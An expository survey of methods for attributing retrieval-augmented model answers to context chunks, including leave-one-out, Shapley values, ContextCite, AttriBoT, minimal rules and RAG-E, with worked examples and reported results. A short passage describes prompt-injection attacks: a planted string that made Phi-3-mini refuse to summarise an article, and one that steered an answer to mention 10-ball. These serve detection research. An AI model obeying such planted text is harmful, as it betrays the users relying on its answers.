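Sampling can make an irrelevant chunk seem to matter. Many systems choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose only one of a prompt's 20 chunks matters, and the generator answers "1932" nine times out of ten. Removing an irrelevant chunk still leaves a 10% chance of a different answer. Across all 19 such removals, the chance that at least one irrelevant chunk seems to matter is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%.

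Running the unedited prompt several times shows how often the answer changes by chance. A chunk should count only if removing it changes the answer more often than that. Sudhi and colleagues describe no such runs in their short paper, though they refer readers to earlier papers for details of their evaluation. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of the noise, if the service offers that setting. Scoring a fixed answer involves no sampling.

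Sudhi and colleagues tried several ways of editing the prompt and preferred leaving out one sentence because it gave the most intuitive explanations. Users rated these explanations lower than those from a method that uses the model's internals (3.42 against 3.98 for completeness, and 3.45 against 4.04 for correctness). Both the preference and the ratings concern plausibility. Another of their findings is more relevant to faithfulness. Models answered questions better when the highest-scoring sentences were the question itself and the part of the context likely to contain the answer. One would expect this if the scores reflect real dependence, but it is a correlation and doesn't test any single explanation.

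### One answer, several statements

A longer answer can draw on different chunks in different sentences. Suppose the generator had written "The bridge is a steel arch. It opened in 1932." Removing C might lower the log-probability of only the first sentence, by 1.50, while removing A might lower that of only the second, by 2.20. The scores for the whole answer would be 1.50 for C and 2.20 for A, which wouldn't show which sentence each chunk affected.

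Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore score selected statements. For a statement that runs from token i to token j, they replace the probability of the whole response with

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The earlier part of the answer, r₁ to rᵢ₋₁, can also carry information from a chunk, a complication that belongs with intermediate reasoning steps. Because log-probabilities are additive, the scores of consecutive statements sum to the score of the whole answer. Splitting an answer takes almost no extra computation, because each run already yields a probability for every token.

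Narrowing the selection to the date also separates content from wording. If the retriever had returned only A, removing it might make "opened" less likely than "was inaugurated" without changing the probability of "1932". A score for the full sentence would mix the two effects, which scoring "1932" alone avoids.

### What leave-one-out costs

A full set of scores takes one pass through the model with the complete context and one more for each piece removed. Scoring 20 chunks takes 21 passes, and scoring 200 sentences takes 201. The system can skip the first pass if it stores the probabilities while it writes the answer.

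Computation grows faster than the number of passes, because each pass reads all but one of the chunks. With 20 chunks, the model reads 20 × 19 = 380 chunks in total. With 40, it reads 40 × 39 = 1,560, about four times as many. Scoring individual sentences takes especially large amounts of computation when documents are long. In one question-answering dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the contexts were Wikipedia articles with 166 sentences on average and 872 at most. Running the passes at the same time on separate computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

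### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to approximate leave-one-out scores at lower cost. They tested it on two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.)

Some of the saving comes from reusing earlier computation. A generator reads from left to right, and what it computes for a token depends only on the tokens before it. If chunk 15 of 20 is removed, the software can therefore reuse the stored results for chunks 1 to 14. Removing the first chunk still means rereading the other 19, while removing the last means rereading none. On average this halves the work, from 380 chunks to 190 in the example above. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times. The scores should be identical to the exact ones, and Liu and colleagues found only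 small differences from rounding.

Coarse-to-fine search saves more computation. AttriBoT first removes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from this shortened context. For 200 sentences in ten paragraphs of 20, the direct method of removing each sentence in turn reads 200 × 199 = 39,800 sentences. Removing each paragraph in turn reads 10 × 180 = 1,800. If two paragraphs are kept, scoring their 40 sentences adds 40 × 39 = 1,560. The total is 3,360, about a twelfth of what the direct method reads.

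The search works only if an important sentence gives its paragraph a high score. On HotpotQA, the score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so this assumption held well there. However, the final scores are computed on a shorter prompt than the one the generator answered from, so a sentence that mattered only in combination with a discarded paragraph could lose its effect.

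A smaller model can also stand in for the generator. It calculates how likely the large model's answer is with and without each piece of context. This works only if its probabilities drop when the same pieces are removed. When an 8B model stood in for Llama 70B, the two models' scores correlated at 0.94, and even a 1B model reached 0.88. Stand-ins from a different model family did somewhat worse. High correlations on average do not guarantee a good explanation of a particular answer. If the large model learned the bridge's opening date in training and the small one did not, removing A lowers the small model's probability for the answer far more, and the score exaggerates how much the large model depended on A.

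Using the small model only as a filter reduces this risk. It selects the most promising pieces, and the large model then scores those. When the 8B model kept ten sentences out of an average of 41, it kept 85% of the sentences that had outlying scores under the large model. The other 15% were missed, because the large model scores only the sentences that the filter keeps.

Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than before, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up lowered mean average precision, which measures how near the top a ranking places the right items, by only 10%. But the right items were sentences that people had marked as important, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this is a test of plausibility. Liu and colleagues also state that the shortcuts preserved agreement with people better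 than agreement with the large model's exact scores. The 10% figure is therefore optimistic for anyone who wants to know what the large model depended on. The fastest settings may be good enough for a quick check of many answers, but for a disputed answer it makes more sense to reuse stored results and run the remaining computation in full.

None of these shortcuts guarantees accuracy, but Liaw and colleagues give a method that does, under a condition they call stability. They treat removal as a matter of degree, from 0 (a piece of context is fully present) to 1 (it is completely masked). The slope of the log-probability at 0 gives a first estimate of each score, but it can be far off if the curve bends between 0 and 1. Their method therefore also estimates corrections for this curvature, by varying the masking of many pieces at once in random combinations. Stability means that these corrections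 shrink fast enough from one order to the next. When it holds, the number of model evaluations depends on the permitted error and not on the length of the context. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations.

There is little evidence so far that language models are stable in this sense. Liaw and colleagues tested a 1B model on a single question with 12 short news items, and the corrections shrank over the four orders they measured. They calculated the exact score of the item that contained the answer and used the new method only for the other eleven. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and concede that computing every score directly may be faster at that size.

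### What a positive score establishes

Chunk A's score of 2.20 means that deleting A causes this generator to be nine times less likely to answer "1932", given this question and these other chunks.

A chunk that the generator misread can score as highly under ablation as one it read correctly, because the calculation never checks the answer against the chunk's text.

A high score also doesn't mean that the chunk supports the answer. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted an adversarial string in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but their ablation method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, even though that sentence supported none of the statements in the output. The model declined to discuss the protester even without the planted string.

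Removing chunk A also doesn't show how it contributed to the answer. A might have supplied the date, or it might have identified the bridge clearly enough for the generator to produce the date from its training. Deleting only "1932" from A would help to separate these possibilities. If the probability stayed at 0.90, the generator could answer without the date in A, and something else in the chunk would account for the score. If it fell to 0.10, the answer would depend on the date in A.

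A score of zero is harder to interpret than a positive one. A generator that has memorized the date can give the same answer without A, whether or not it used A when A was present. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores only weakly distinguish memory from context. Nematov and colleagues also point out that leave-one-out measures a chunk's effect only when all the others are present. If the retriever had also returned B, deleting A alone would have changed nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore advise removing duplicate text before calculating scores.

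## How is credit shared when chunks overlap or depend on one another?

With the newspaper article B back in the bridge prompt, the context again contains C, A, B and D. Deleting either A or B alone now changes nothing, because the other still gives the date. Every chunk has a leave-one-out score of zero, yet deleting A and B together lowers the probability by 0.80. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out scores might conclude that the answer came from the generator's memory.

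Retrieved chunks tend to overlap in this way because the retriever picks them all for their similarity to the same question. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that several documents may contain the same helpful content, worded identically or differently. Removing duplicate text before calculating scores therefore solves only part of the problem, since a history page and a newspaper article can give the same date but have little else in common.

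Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested how much removing one chunk at a time misses. They took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting chunks, and had Qwen-3 8B answer them with one, the other or both missing. The F1 score fell by 0.205 without one chunk, by 0.186 without the other, and by 0.493 without both. In seven questions (13.7%), neither single removal did any harm but the joint removal did. Jain and Vedam call these cases "strong complementary", but chunks that can replace each other are closer to duplicates.

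The averages overstate the interaction. For each question, Jain and Vedam also compared removing both chunks with the more harmful single removal. The extra loss averaged only 0.046, and 41 of the 51 questions showed none. The single-removal averages are low partly because the first chunk mattered for some questions and the second for others. Leave-one-out would have been adequate for most of these questions but badly wrong for about one in seven.

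### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members in 1953, and it carries over to chunks. Start with an empty context and add the chunks one at a time in some order. Credit each chunk with the change in the answer's probability at the moment it enters. A chunk's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

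n is the number of chunks, v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the chunks in S, and the sum includes every set S that does not contain chunk i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n chunks in which exactly the chunks in S come before i.

In the bridge example, A changes the probability only if B has not yet been added. Four sets contain neither A nor B: the empty set, with weight 1/4, and {C}, {D} and {C, D}, with weight 1/12 each. The weights add up to 1/2, because A comes before B in half of all orders. A's Shapley value is therefore 1/2 × 0.80 = 0.40. B also gets 0.40, and C and D get zero.

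Nematov and colleagues list four conditions, or axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole effect of the context, here 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.
- **Symmetry:** two chunks that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a chunk that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two measures, each chunk's value is the sum of its values under the two.

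Nematov and colleagues add that these conditions generally fail for RAG because the effects of chunks do not simply add up. That seems to confuse the additivity axiom with a requirement that the joint effect of chunks equal the sum of their separate effects. The axiom concerns adding two measures, such as the log-probabilities of two sentences of an answer. The separate effects of A and B do not sum to their joint effect, but their values of 0.40 still satisfy all four axioms.

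Awkwardly, however, efficiency can lower a chunk's share when the retriever returns another chunk with the same information. If it had also returned the engineer's report, which gives the same date in other words, the three dated chunks would get 0.27 each, so A's share would fall although its text had not changed. An experiment by Jain and Vedam shows that an extra copy can have little effect on the answer. They gave Qwen-3 8B five chunks for each of 200 HotpotQA questions, then removed, replaced or copied one of them, where possible a supporting chunk that the model had reported using. They repeated the test with GPT-5.2 on 100 questions.

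| Change to one chunk | Correct answers, Qwen-3 8B | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Replaced with a chunk that gives no support | 27.0% | 49% |
| Copied | 58.5% | 67% |

Adding a copy of a chunk did not change how many answers Qwen got right, and the small drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant. But if a chunk is the only source of an answer, copying it halves its Shapley value. Anyone reporting Shapley values should therefore group near-identical chunks first, or give the total for the group.

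Adding copies somewhat changed which chunks the models reported using, and on one question it lowered Qwen's stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, although the answer stayed the same.

### Duplicates and joint requirements

Now suppose the user asks when the engineer who designed the bridge was born. Chunk P names the engineer, and chunk Q gives the engineer's birth year without mentioning the bridge. The correct answer has probability 0.90 if the context contains both chunks, and 0.10 otherwise.

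P and Q each have a leave-one-out drop of 0.80. These drops total 1.60, twice what the context contributed. In the Shapley calculation, the chunk that enters second always gets the credit, and each chunk enters second in half of all orders. P and Q therefore get 0.40 each, the same as A and B.

A pairwise interaction term separates the two situations. It compares the joint effect of two chunks with the sum of their separate effects:

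I(i, j) = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

For A and B this is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80. For P and Q it is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = +0.80. (If the other chunks in the prompt also matter, one averages the term over the sets of other chunks that could be present.)

| Pair | Drop from removing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, either of which is enough | 0 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
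| P and Q, both of which are necessary | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.80 |

Reporting leave-one-out scores next to the Shapley values would also show the difference here without running any more prompts, since the exact Shapley calculation already includes every prompt with one chunk missing.

Nematov and colleagues tested several attribution methods on invented facts that no model could have memorized. For one type of question, two of the ten documents were near-duplicates. With Mistral 7B as the generator, the duplicate that came first got the higher score, and swapping their order swapped the scores. The researchers call this a position bias, but in the example they print, the generator copied the phrasing of whichever duplicate came first. The probability of a fixed answer depends on its phrasing as well as its content, so the first duplicate's higher score may accurately reflect its influence on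 the answer.

Another type of question required two steps, such as finding the salary of a planet's most popular actor. One document named the actor and another gave her salary. All the methods gave much more credit to the salary document, whichever order the documents were in, and Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the document naming the actor. But symmetry guarantees equal Shapley values if neither document is useful alone. The salary document also names the actor and describes her as one of the highest earners, which may be enough for a good guess. If so, the unequal scores accurately reflect that this generator depended less on having both documents than the question's design intended.

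Nematov and colleagues also used questions with two-part answers, where each document supplied one part. They say that the documents' values alone cannot distinguish this case from duplicates. That is true if each document has a single score, but with log-probability as v, the interaction term should be near zero for two separate parts and clearly negative for duplicates.

Measuring interactions requires more computation as the number of inputs grows. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that one earlier framework was limited to about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It uses a sparse Fourier transform to search for them, which recovers the main components of a signal from relatively few samples. *SPEX* reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

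*SPEX* also reports that its interactions on HotpotQA agree with human annotations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a set of words without indicating which ones belong together, so their annotations are a poor match for results about combinations. Agreement with human annotations would show only that the interactions seem plausible to people.

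### How ContextCite estimates scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid testing every combination by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts how the generator's output changes under ablation. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make a series of shortened prompts, tossing a coin for each piece to decide whether to keep it.
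3. For each prompt, calculate the probability p of the original answer and convert it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model to the results: logit(p) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is 1 if the prompt contains piece i and 0 if it does not.
5. Use each weight wᵢ as the score of piece i.

The logit is used because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can be any number. It turns a probability of 0.90 into 2.20 and 0.10 into −2.20.

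Step 4 uses LASSO, a fitting method that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ|. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this with their finding that a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. If k of d pieces matter, the number of prompts needed grows only in proportion to k × log d. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Removing the two most important sentences together had roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suits a linear model.

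The main tests, in 2024, covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). The generators were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 shortened prompts and used two measures of quality:

- **Top-k log-probability drop:** remove the one, three or five pieces with the highest scores and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls.
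- **Linear datamodeling score:** remove random sets of pieces, predict each result by adding up the scores of the pieces that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities.

With only 32 prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and the semantic similarity between each piece and the answer, and it improved with more prompts. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini, so their success on one model is weak evidence that they will work on another. In a smaller test with Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again performed best.

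No method can beat leave-one-out when only one piece is removed, because leave-one-out directly measures the resulting drop, so ContextCite's advantage must come from removing several pieces. The linear datamodeling score somewhat favours ContextCite because its surrogate model is trained on the same task, predicting the effect of random removals. Scores were lower when the pieces were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

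### Checking, pruning and detecting attacks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also put the scores to practical use. To check an answer, they showed Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring pieces and asked it whether the answer followed from them. They took the probability of "yes" as a measure of the answer's correctness. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this separated right from wrong answers substantially better than showing the model the whole context. (They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one.)

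Having the model answer again from the highest-scoring pieces alone also raised its F1 score on both datasets, even though those pieces had produced the original answer, including when it was wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish errors caused by relying on the wrong sentences from errors caused by misreading the right ones amid irrelevant text. Pruning can't fix the first kind because it keeps the wrong sentences, but it can help with the second by removing the irrelevant text. The improvement suggests that the second kind does occur.

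Their third use was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a text that the system will retrieve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. That figure mostly reflects the results on Llama-3-8B, where it ranked the planted text first for 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 computer-optimised ones.

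Some of the misses came from attacks that only partly worked. In one, the planted text was an instruction to mention 10-ball, and the answer was otherwise an ordinary description of a pool player. This kind of detector is most reliable for attacks that take over the whole answer, which readers are also more likely to notice.

### Where a linear fit fails

A linear model has no term for interactions, so it cannot fit the effects of chunks such as A and B exactly. Suppose ContextCite tests all four combinations of A and B equally often and fits the results without a penalty. The best fit gives each chunk a weight of 2.20 and sets the intercept b to −1.10.

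| Dated chunks in the prompt | Actual logit | Fitted logit | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A only | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B only | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The fit misses every case by 1.10. It does show that both chunks are important, which leave-one-out did not. But P and Q also get weights of 2.20 each, and only b differs, at −3.30. Like Shapley values, the weights cannot be used to tell duplicates from joint requirements.

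With more copies, the weights understate the chunks' total effect even further. If five chunks contained the date, on average only one random prompt in 32 would lack all five. Each chunk's expected weight would be 0.27, so the five weights would add up to about 1.4, although the total effect on the logit is 4.4. In about 36% of runs with 32 prompts, every prompt would contain at least one of the five chunks, so the probability would never fall and the fit would give all five a score of zero.

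Cohen-Wang and colleagues say the linear fit may fail when many pieces repeat the same information. They advise users to set aside a few shortened prompts and check the surrogate model's predictions on them, for example with the linear datamodeling score. That score is a rank correlation, so it can be high even when the predicted values are wrong. The poor fit in the table above still gets 0.82 across its four cases because it puts them in nearly the right order. Comparing the predicted and actual values directly would reveal the errors.

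### How close are the cheap methods?

Nematov and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with exact Shapley values, using log-probability as v. They chose 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ, and gave each question ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one irrelevant. Ten documents have only 1,024 possible subsets, so they could test them all.

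Kernel SHAP and ContextCite came closest to the exact values. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to random prompts, but weights them so that the fitted scores estimate Shapley values. A prompt that keeps k of d documents gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from d. With ten documents, a prompt that keeps one gets 70 times the weight of a prompt that keeps five. Randl and colleagues call the method's assumption that documents are independent unrealistic, because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

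Most methods usually picked the same most important document as the exact calculation. A harder test was to find the group of documents whose joint removal lowered the answer's log-probability most. The table gives the share of this group that each method found on Natural Questions when the group had three documents. Picking three at random would find 0.30 of the group on average.

| Method | Subsets tested | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
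|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 100 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Truncated Monte Carlo adds documents in random orders and averages each document's credit across those orders. A full order of ten documents takes about ten evaluations, so a budget of 100 evaluations covers only about ten orders, which helps explain the method's lower scores.

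Even exact Shapley values missed about a quarter of the documents, partly because they don't measure the effect of removing documents together. Suppose three documents contain the date and a fourth raises the probability by 0.05 whatever else is present. The three documents with the date have Shapley values of 0.27 each and take the top two places, but removing two of them has no effect because the third remains. Removing the fourth document and any other would lower the probability by 0.05.

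Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference between the two linear methods. In their tests, ContextCite identified more influential pieces than Kernel SHAP, especially with few prompts. They scored dozens of sentences, whereas Nematov and colleagues scored ten documents, and a small sample of prompts covers a much smaller share of the possible combinations when there are more pieces to score.

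### Rules and minimal sets

An explanation can list the combinations of chunks that determine the answer instead of dividing credit among them. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of rule. Under a retention rule, the output meets a chosen condition whenever every chunk in a given set is present, whatever else the prompt contains. Under an omission rule, the output meets the condition whenever every chunk in the set is absent. The paper reports only minimal rules, which would no longer hold if any chunk were removed from the set.

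If the generator answers correctly exactly when the probability is 0.90, the minimal rules for the two examples are mirror images:

| Rule | Bridge's opening date | Engineer's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping this set guarantees the right answer | {A} or {B} | {P, Q} |
| Removing this set guarantees a wrong answer | {A, B} | {P} or {Q} |

A reader can see immediately which chunks are interchangeable and which work only together. Rorseth and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that wrongly plays down a treatment for Long COVID. Among its five documents, D2 and D4 together always produce a misinformed answer, though neither guarantees one alone, so someone repairing the system should inspect both.

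The search starts with the full context and then tries smaller and smaller sets. Once a set fails the condition, none of its subsets can be a valid retention rule, so the search skips them. In the bridge example, {C, D} fails, which rules out {C}, {D} and the empty set and leaves 13 of the 16 sets to test. With more chunks, the search can skip more sets, but in the worst case it must still test every one.

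Rorseth and colleagues tested the search with GPT-4o-mini on 120 HotpotQA questions, each with exactly three supporting sentences, and used up to six sentences as context. With all three supporting sentences available, roughly half of all sets were valid retention rules for a correct answer. Only one set in eight would have qualified if the model had always needed all three. The share would be one half if the model needed a single sentence, although the average could also mix questions the model answers from any context with questions that need all three. Either way, many of these questions seem to require combining fewer facts than the dataset's labels imply, which is consistent with Jain and Vedam's finding that removing one chunk often caused all the damage.

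These rules are exact only for the chunks and order tested, and only if the same prompt always produces the same answer. With random sampling, one atypical answer can cause a true rule to be rejected. The pass-or-fail condition, like any comparison of newly written answers, also misses changes in probability too small to alter the answer.

### What each method costs

The number of prompts to score depends on how many combinations a method examines.

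| Method | 5 chunks | 10 chunks | 20 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 16 | 56 | 211 |
| ContextCite, smallest setting tested | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Exact Shapley values, or rules in the worst case | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Exact Shapley values for 20 chunks would take about 12 days at one prompt per second. Adding the removal of every pair to leave-one-out would take far fewer prompts and would reveal the joint effect of A and B, but it would find no effect if three chunks contained the date.

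Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the compute ContextCite needs at 32 times that of generating the answer. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) avoids most of this computation by using a network of only 3 million parameters to estimate the value of each piece of context from sentence embeddings. This makes it practical to filter chunks routinely. However, using the scores to explain an answer would require checking them against the generator, because they come from a different model.

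Exact Shapley values are the easy choice for a system that puts five chunks in the prompt. They take 32 prompts, the same number that ContextCite uses in its smallest setting. The results also give the leave-one-out scores, every pairwise interaction and, if the generator writes an answer to each prompt, the minimal rules.

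## Does the generator use the chunks that score highest?

In the bridge example, the generator does not use the highest-scoring chunk. C has a similarity score of 0.84 but a Shapley value of zero, while A and B, which rank second and third, share all the credit. To find out how often this happens in real systems, Randl and colleagues built RAG-E (January 2026), a framework that explains the retriever and the generator separately for the same question and then compares the results.

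They combined two embedding retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three generators: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from PopQA (200 questions), QAMPARI (100 questions, each with at least five correct answers) and TREC CAsT 2019 (100 questions from conversations). Each prompt contained the ten top-ranked chunks in order. The chunks averaged about 50 to 90 words.

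For the retriever, RAG-E uses integrated gradients to divide each similarity score among the words. For the generator, it estimates each chunk's Shapley value for each token of the answer, then sums them over the tokens. Exact values for ten chunks would require 1,024 prompts, so RAG-E scores only 100. It picks them in pairs that together contain every chunk once, so if one prompt contains chunks 1 to 4, its partner contains chunks 5 to 10. It then fits Kernel SHAP 200 times to different selections from these results and averages the fits. Refitting takes little compute because the generator does not have to run again.

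In a check with five chunks, the averaging brought the estimates closer to exact Shapley values. It did not improve faithfulness on a masking test like the one for retrievers. With 20 prompts, plain Kernel SHAP and the averaged version both scored 0.71 on this test. ContextCite scored only 0.38, but the test favours methods that score each output token separately, whereas Randl and colleagues had ContextCite score whole answers and then spread each score evenly over the tokens.

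### How often the two rankings disagree

Across the datasets, the credit a chunk got for the generator's answer had no meaningful correlation with the retriever's score for that chunk. The retrievers relied heavily on names and other keywords, while the generators used chunks in a nearly all-or-nothing way. In the four examples that Randl and colleagues print, the chunks that mattered got 33% to 45% of the credit each, and no other chunk got more than 15%.

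Randl and colleagues count two kinds of disagreement. "Wasted retrieval" occurs when the retriever's top chunk is not among the generator's top *k* by credit. "Noise distraction" occurs when the generator's top chunk is not among the retriever's top *k*. The table gives the percentage of questions affected when *k* is 3, with ranges across retrievers and, in the TREC CAsT and QAMPARI rows, across generators.

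| Dataset and generator | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 76.5–77.5% | 76–83% |
| PopQA, Qwen | 72–74.5% | 79–79.5% |
| PopQA, Gemma | 40.5–41.5% | 31.5–38.5% |
| TREC CAsT, all three | 32–47% | 30–48% |
| QAMPARI, all three | 16–41% | 15–44% |
| Two unrelated rankings of ten chunks | 70% | 70% |

The last row is a baseline calculated for comparison, not a result from the paper. When chunks were ranked by their credit for the answer, the rankings for Llama and Qwen on PopQA agreed with the retriever's slightly less often than a random order would. Gemma received the same chunks, and its rankings agreed with the retriever's far more often, so the retriever cannot be the only cause of the low agreement. One possible explanation is that Llama and Qwen answered more of these questions from parametric memory. Every chunk would then get very little credit,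 but one would still rank first.

Elsewhere the agreement was well above chance. On QAMPARI with DRAGON and Qwen, the retriever and the generator had the same top chunk for 53% of questions, compared with the 10% expected if their rankings were unrelated. Randl and colleagues conclude that retrievers and generators are systematically misaligned, but this describes PopQA better than the other two datasets.

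### WARG, a measure of agreement

Counting disagreements ignores the size of the differences between scores. Randl and colleagues therefore propose WARG (Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator). It first divides the chunks into used and unused. With n chunks in the prompt, a chunk counts as used if its share of the positive credit exceeds 1.5/n. Then

WARG = (mean score of used chunks − mean score of unused chunks) / (the largest difference possible with the same number of used chunks)

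The result is 1 if the generator used the highest-scoring chunks. It is negative if the used chunks scored lower on average than the unused ones. RAG-E sets any value below −1 to −1.

In the bridge example, A and B each have half the credit, which is above the threshold of 1.5/4 = 0.375. Their mean similarity score is (0.79 + 0.71)/2 = 0.75, the same as the mean for C and D, (0.84 + 0.66)/2. The difference would be largest if the generator used A and C, whose mean is 0.815, and not B and D, whose mean is 0.685.

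WARG = (0.75 − 0.75) / (0.815 − 0.685) = 0

The retriever's ranking therefore did not help predict which chunks the generator used. If B had contained no date, A would have received all the credit, and WARG would have been 0.053/0.12 = 0.44 with the same similarity scores.

The threshold fails when many chunks repeat the same fact. If three of the four chunks gave the date, each would have a third of the credit, which is below 0.375, so no chunk would count as used and the formula would be undefined. With ten chunks, this happens once seven or more share the credit equally.

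To validate WARG, Randl and colleagues put five retrieved chunks and five random ones in each prompt and assigned scores that fell from the first position to the last. WARG averaged between 0.40 and 0.76 when the retrieved chunks came first, and between −0.15 and −0.49 when they came last. It separated the two arrangements more clearly than ordinary correlations did. The generators therefore mostly relied on the retrieved chunks, whether they came first or last.

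On PopQA, answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one, and on QAMPARI they were more than four times as likely. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since one of the printed examples has a WARG of exactly 1 and a wrong answer.

### A test with known answers

RAG-E compares the two traces with each other but has no independent record of where the answer was. Liu, Wang and colleagues built prompts with known answer locations for *The Laws of Context Allocation*, an August 2026 study of generative search. Each prompt contained two chunks with different correct answers and other chunks with none. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well each method ranked the two answer chunks above the rest.

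When the other chunks came from unrelated questions, BM25 and the cosine between question and chunk scored close to 1 with 24 chunks in the prompt, while leave-one-out scored 0.829. The order reversed when the retriever had returned the other chunks for the same question. With three chunks in the prompt, BM25 scored 0.444, cosine 0.484 and leave-one-out 0.876.

Liu, Wang and colleagues call the first result a "diagnostic illusion". A more charitable reading is that similarity is good at finding relevant chunks but much less useful for telling them apart once they are in the prompt. Every chunk in the second test had already passed a search based on similarity, so the remaining differences in score are a poor guide to which ones contain the answer. Explaining a real answer also requires comparing chunks that have already passed such a search. Leave-one-out may also be slightly more accurate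 than its AUROC suggests, because a generator that ignored one of the answer chunks would lower the AUROC even if the method had correctly detected this.

### Similarity between the answer and a chunk

A second kind of similarity trace starts from the finished answer. The software embeds each chunk and each sentence of the answer, then lists the chunk with the highest cosine similarity to each sentence as that sentence's source. This needs no access to the generator and no further runs of it.

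Such a trace finds text that resembles the answer. Suppose that "The bridge opened in 1932" has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with A, 0.80 with B, 0.78 with D and 0.60 with C. The trace now puts C last, which improves on the retriever's ranking, but D scores close to A because its sentence differs mainly in the year. The calculation uses only the texts, so all four scores would be the same if the generator had ignored the context and answered from memory. The trace therefore provides corroborative attribution at best, and it can fail even at that, since D scores highly despite giving a different year.

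ContextCite matched or beat answer similarity, among other baselines, in tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Those tests measured the effect of removing text, which put answer similarity at a disadvantage because it never runs the generator. But measuring that effect is the right way to test a claim about what the generator used.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared leave-one-out and similarity in a system that writes several answers to one question in turn and tries to choose chunks for each round that the generator has not yet used. Estimating use by leave-one-out raised the share of correct answers found by 1.4 percentage points, compared with assuming that the generator used every chunk equally. Estimating it by similarity changed the share by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the similarity result to the retrieved chunks all being close to the answer in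 meaning, which makes their similarity scores nearly the same.

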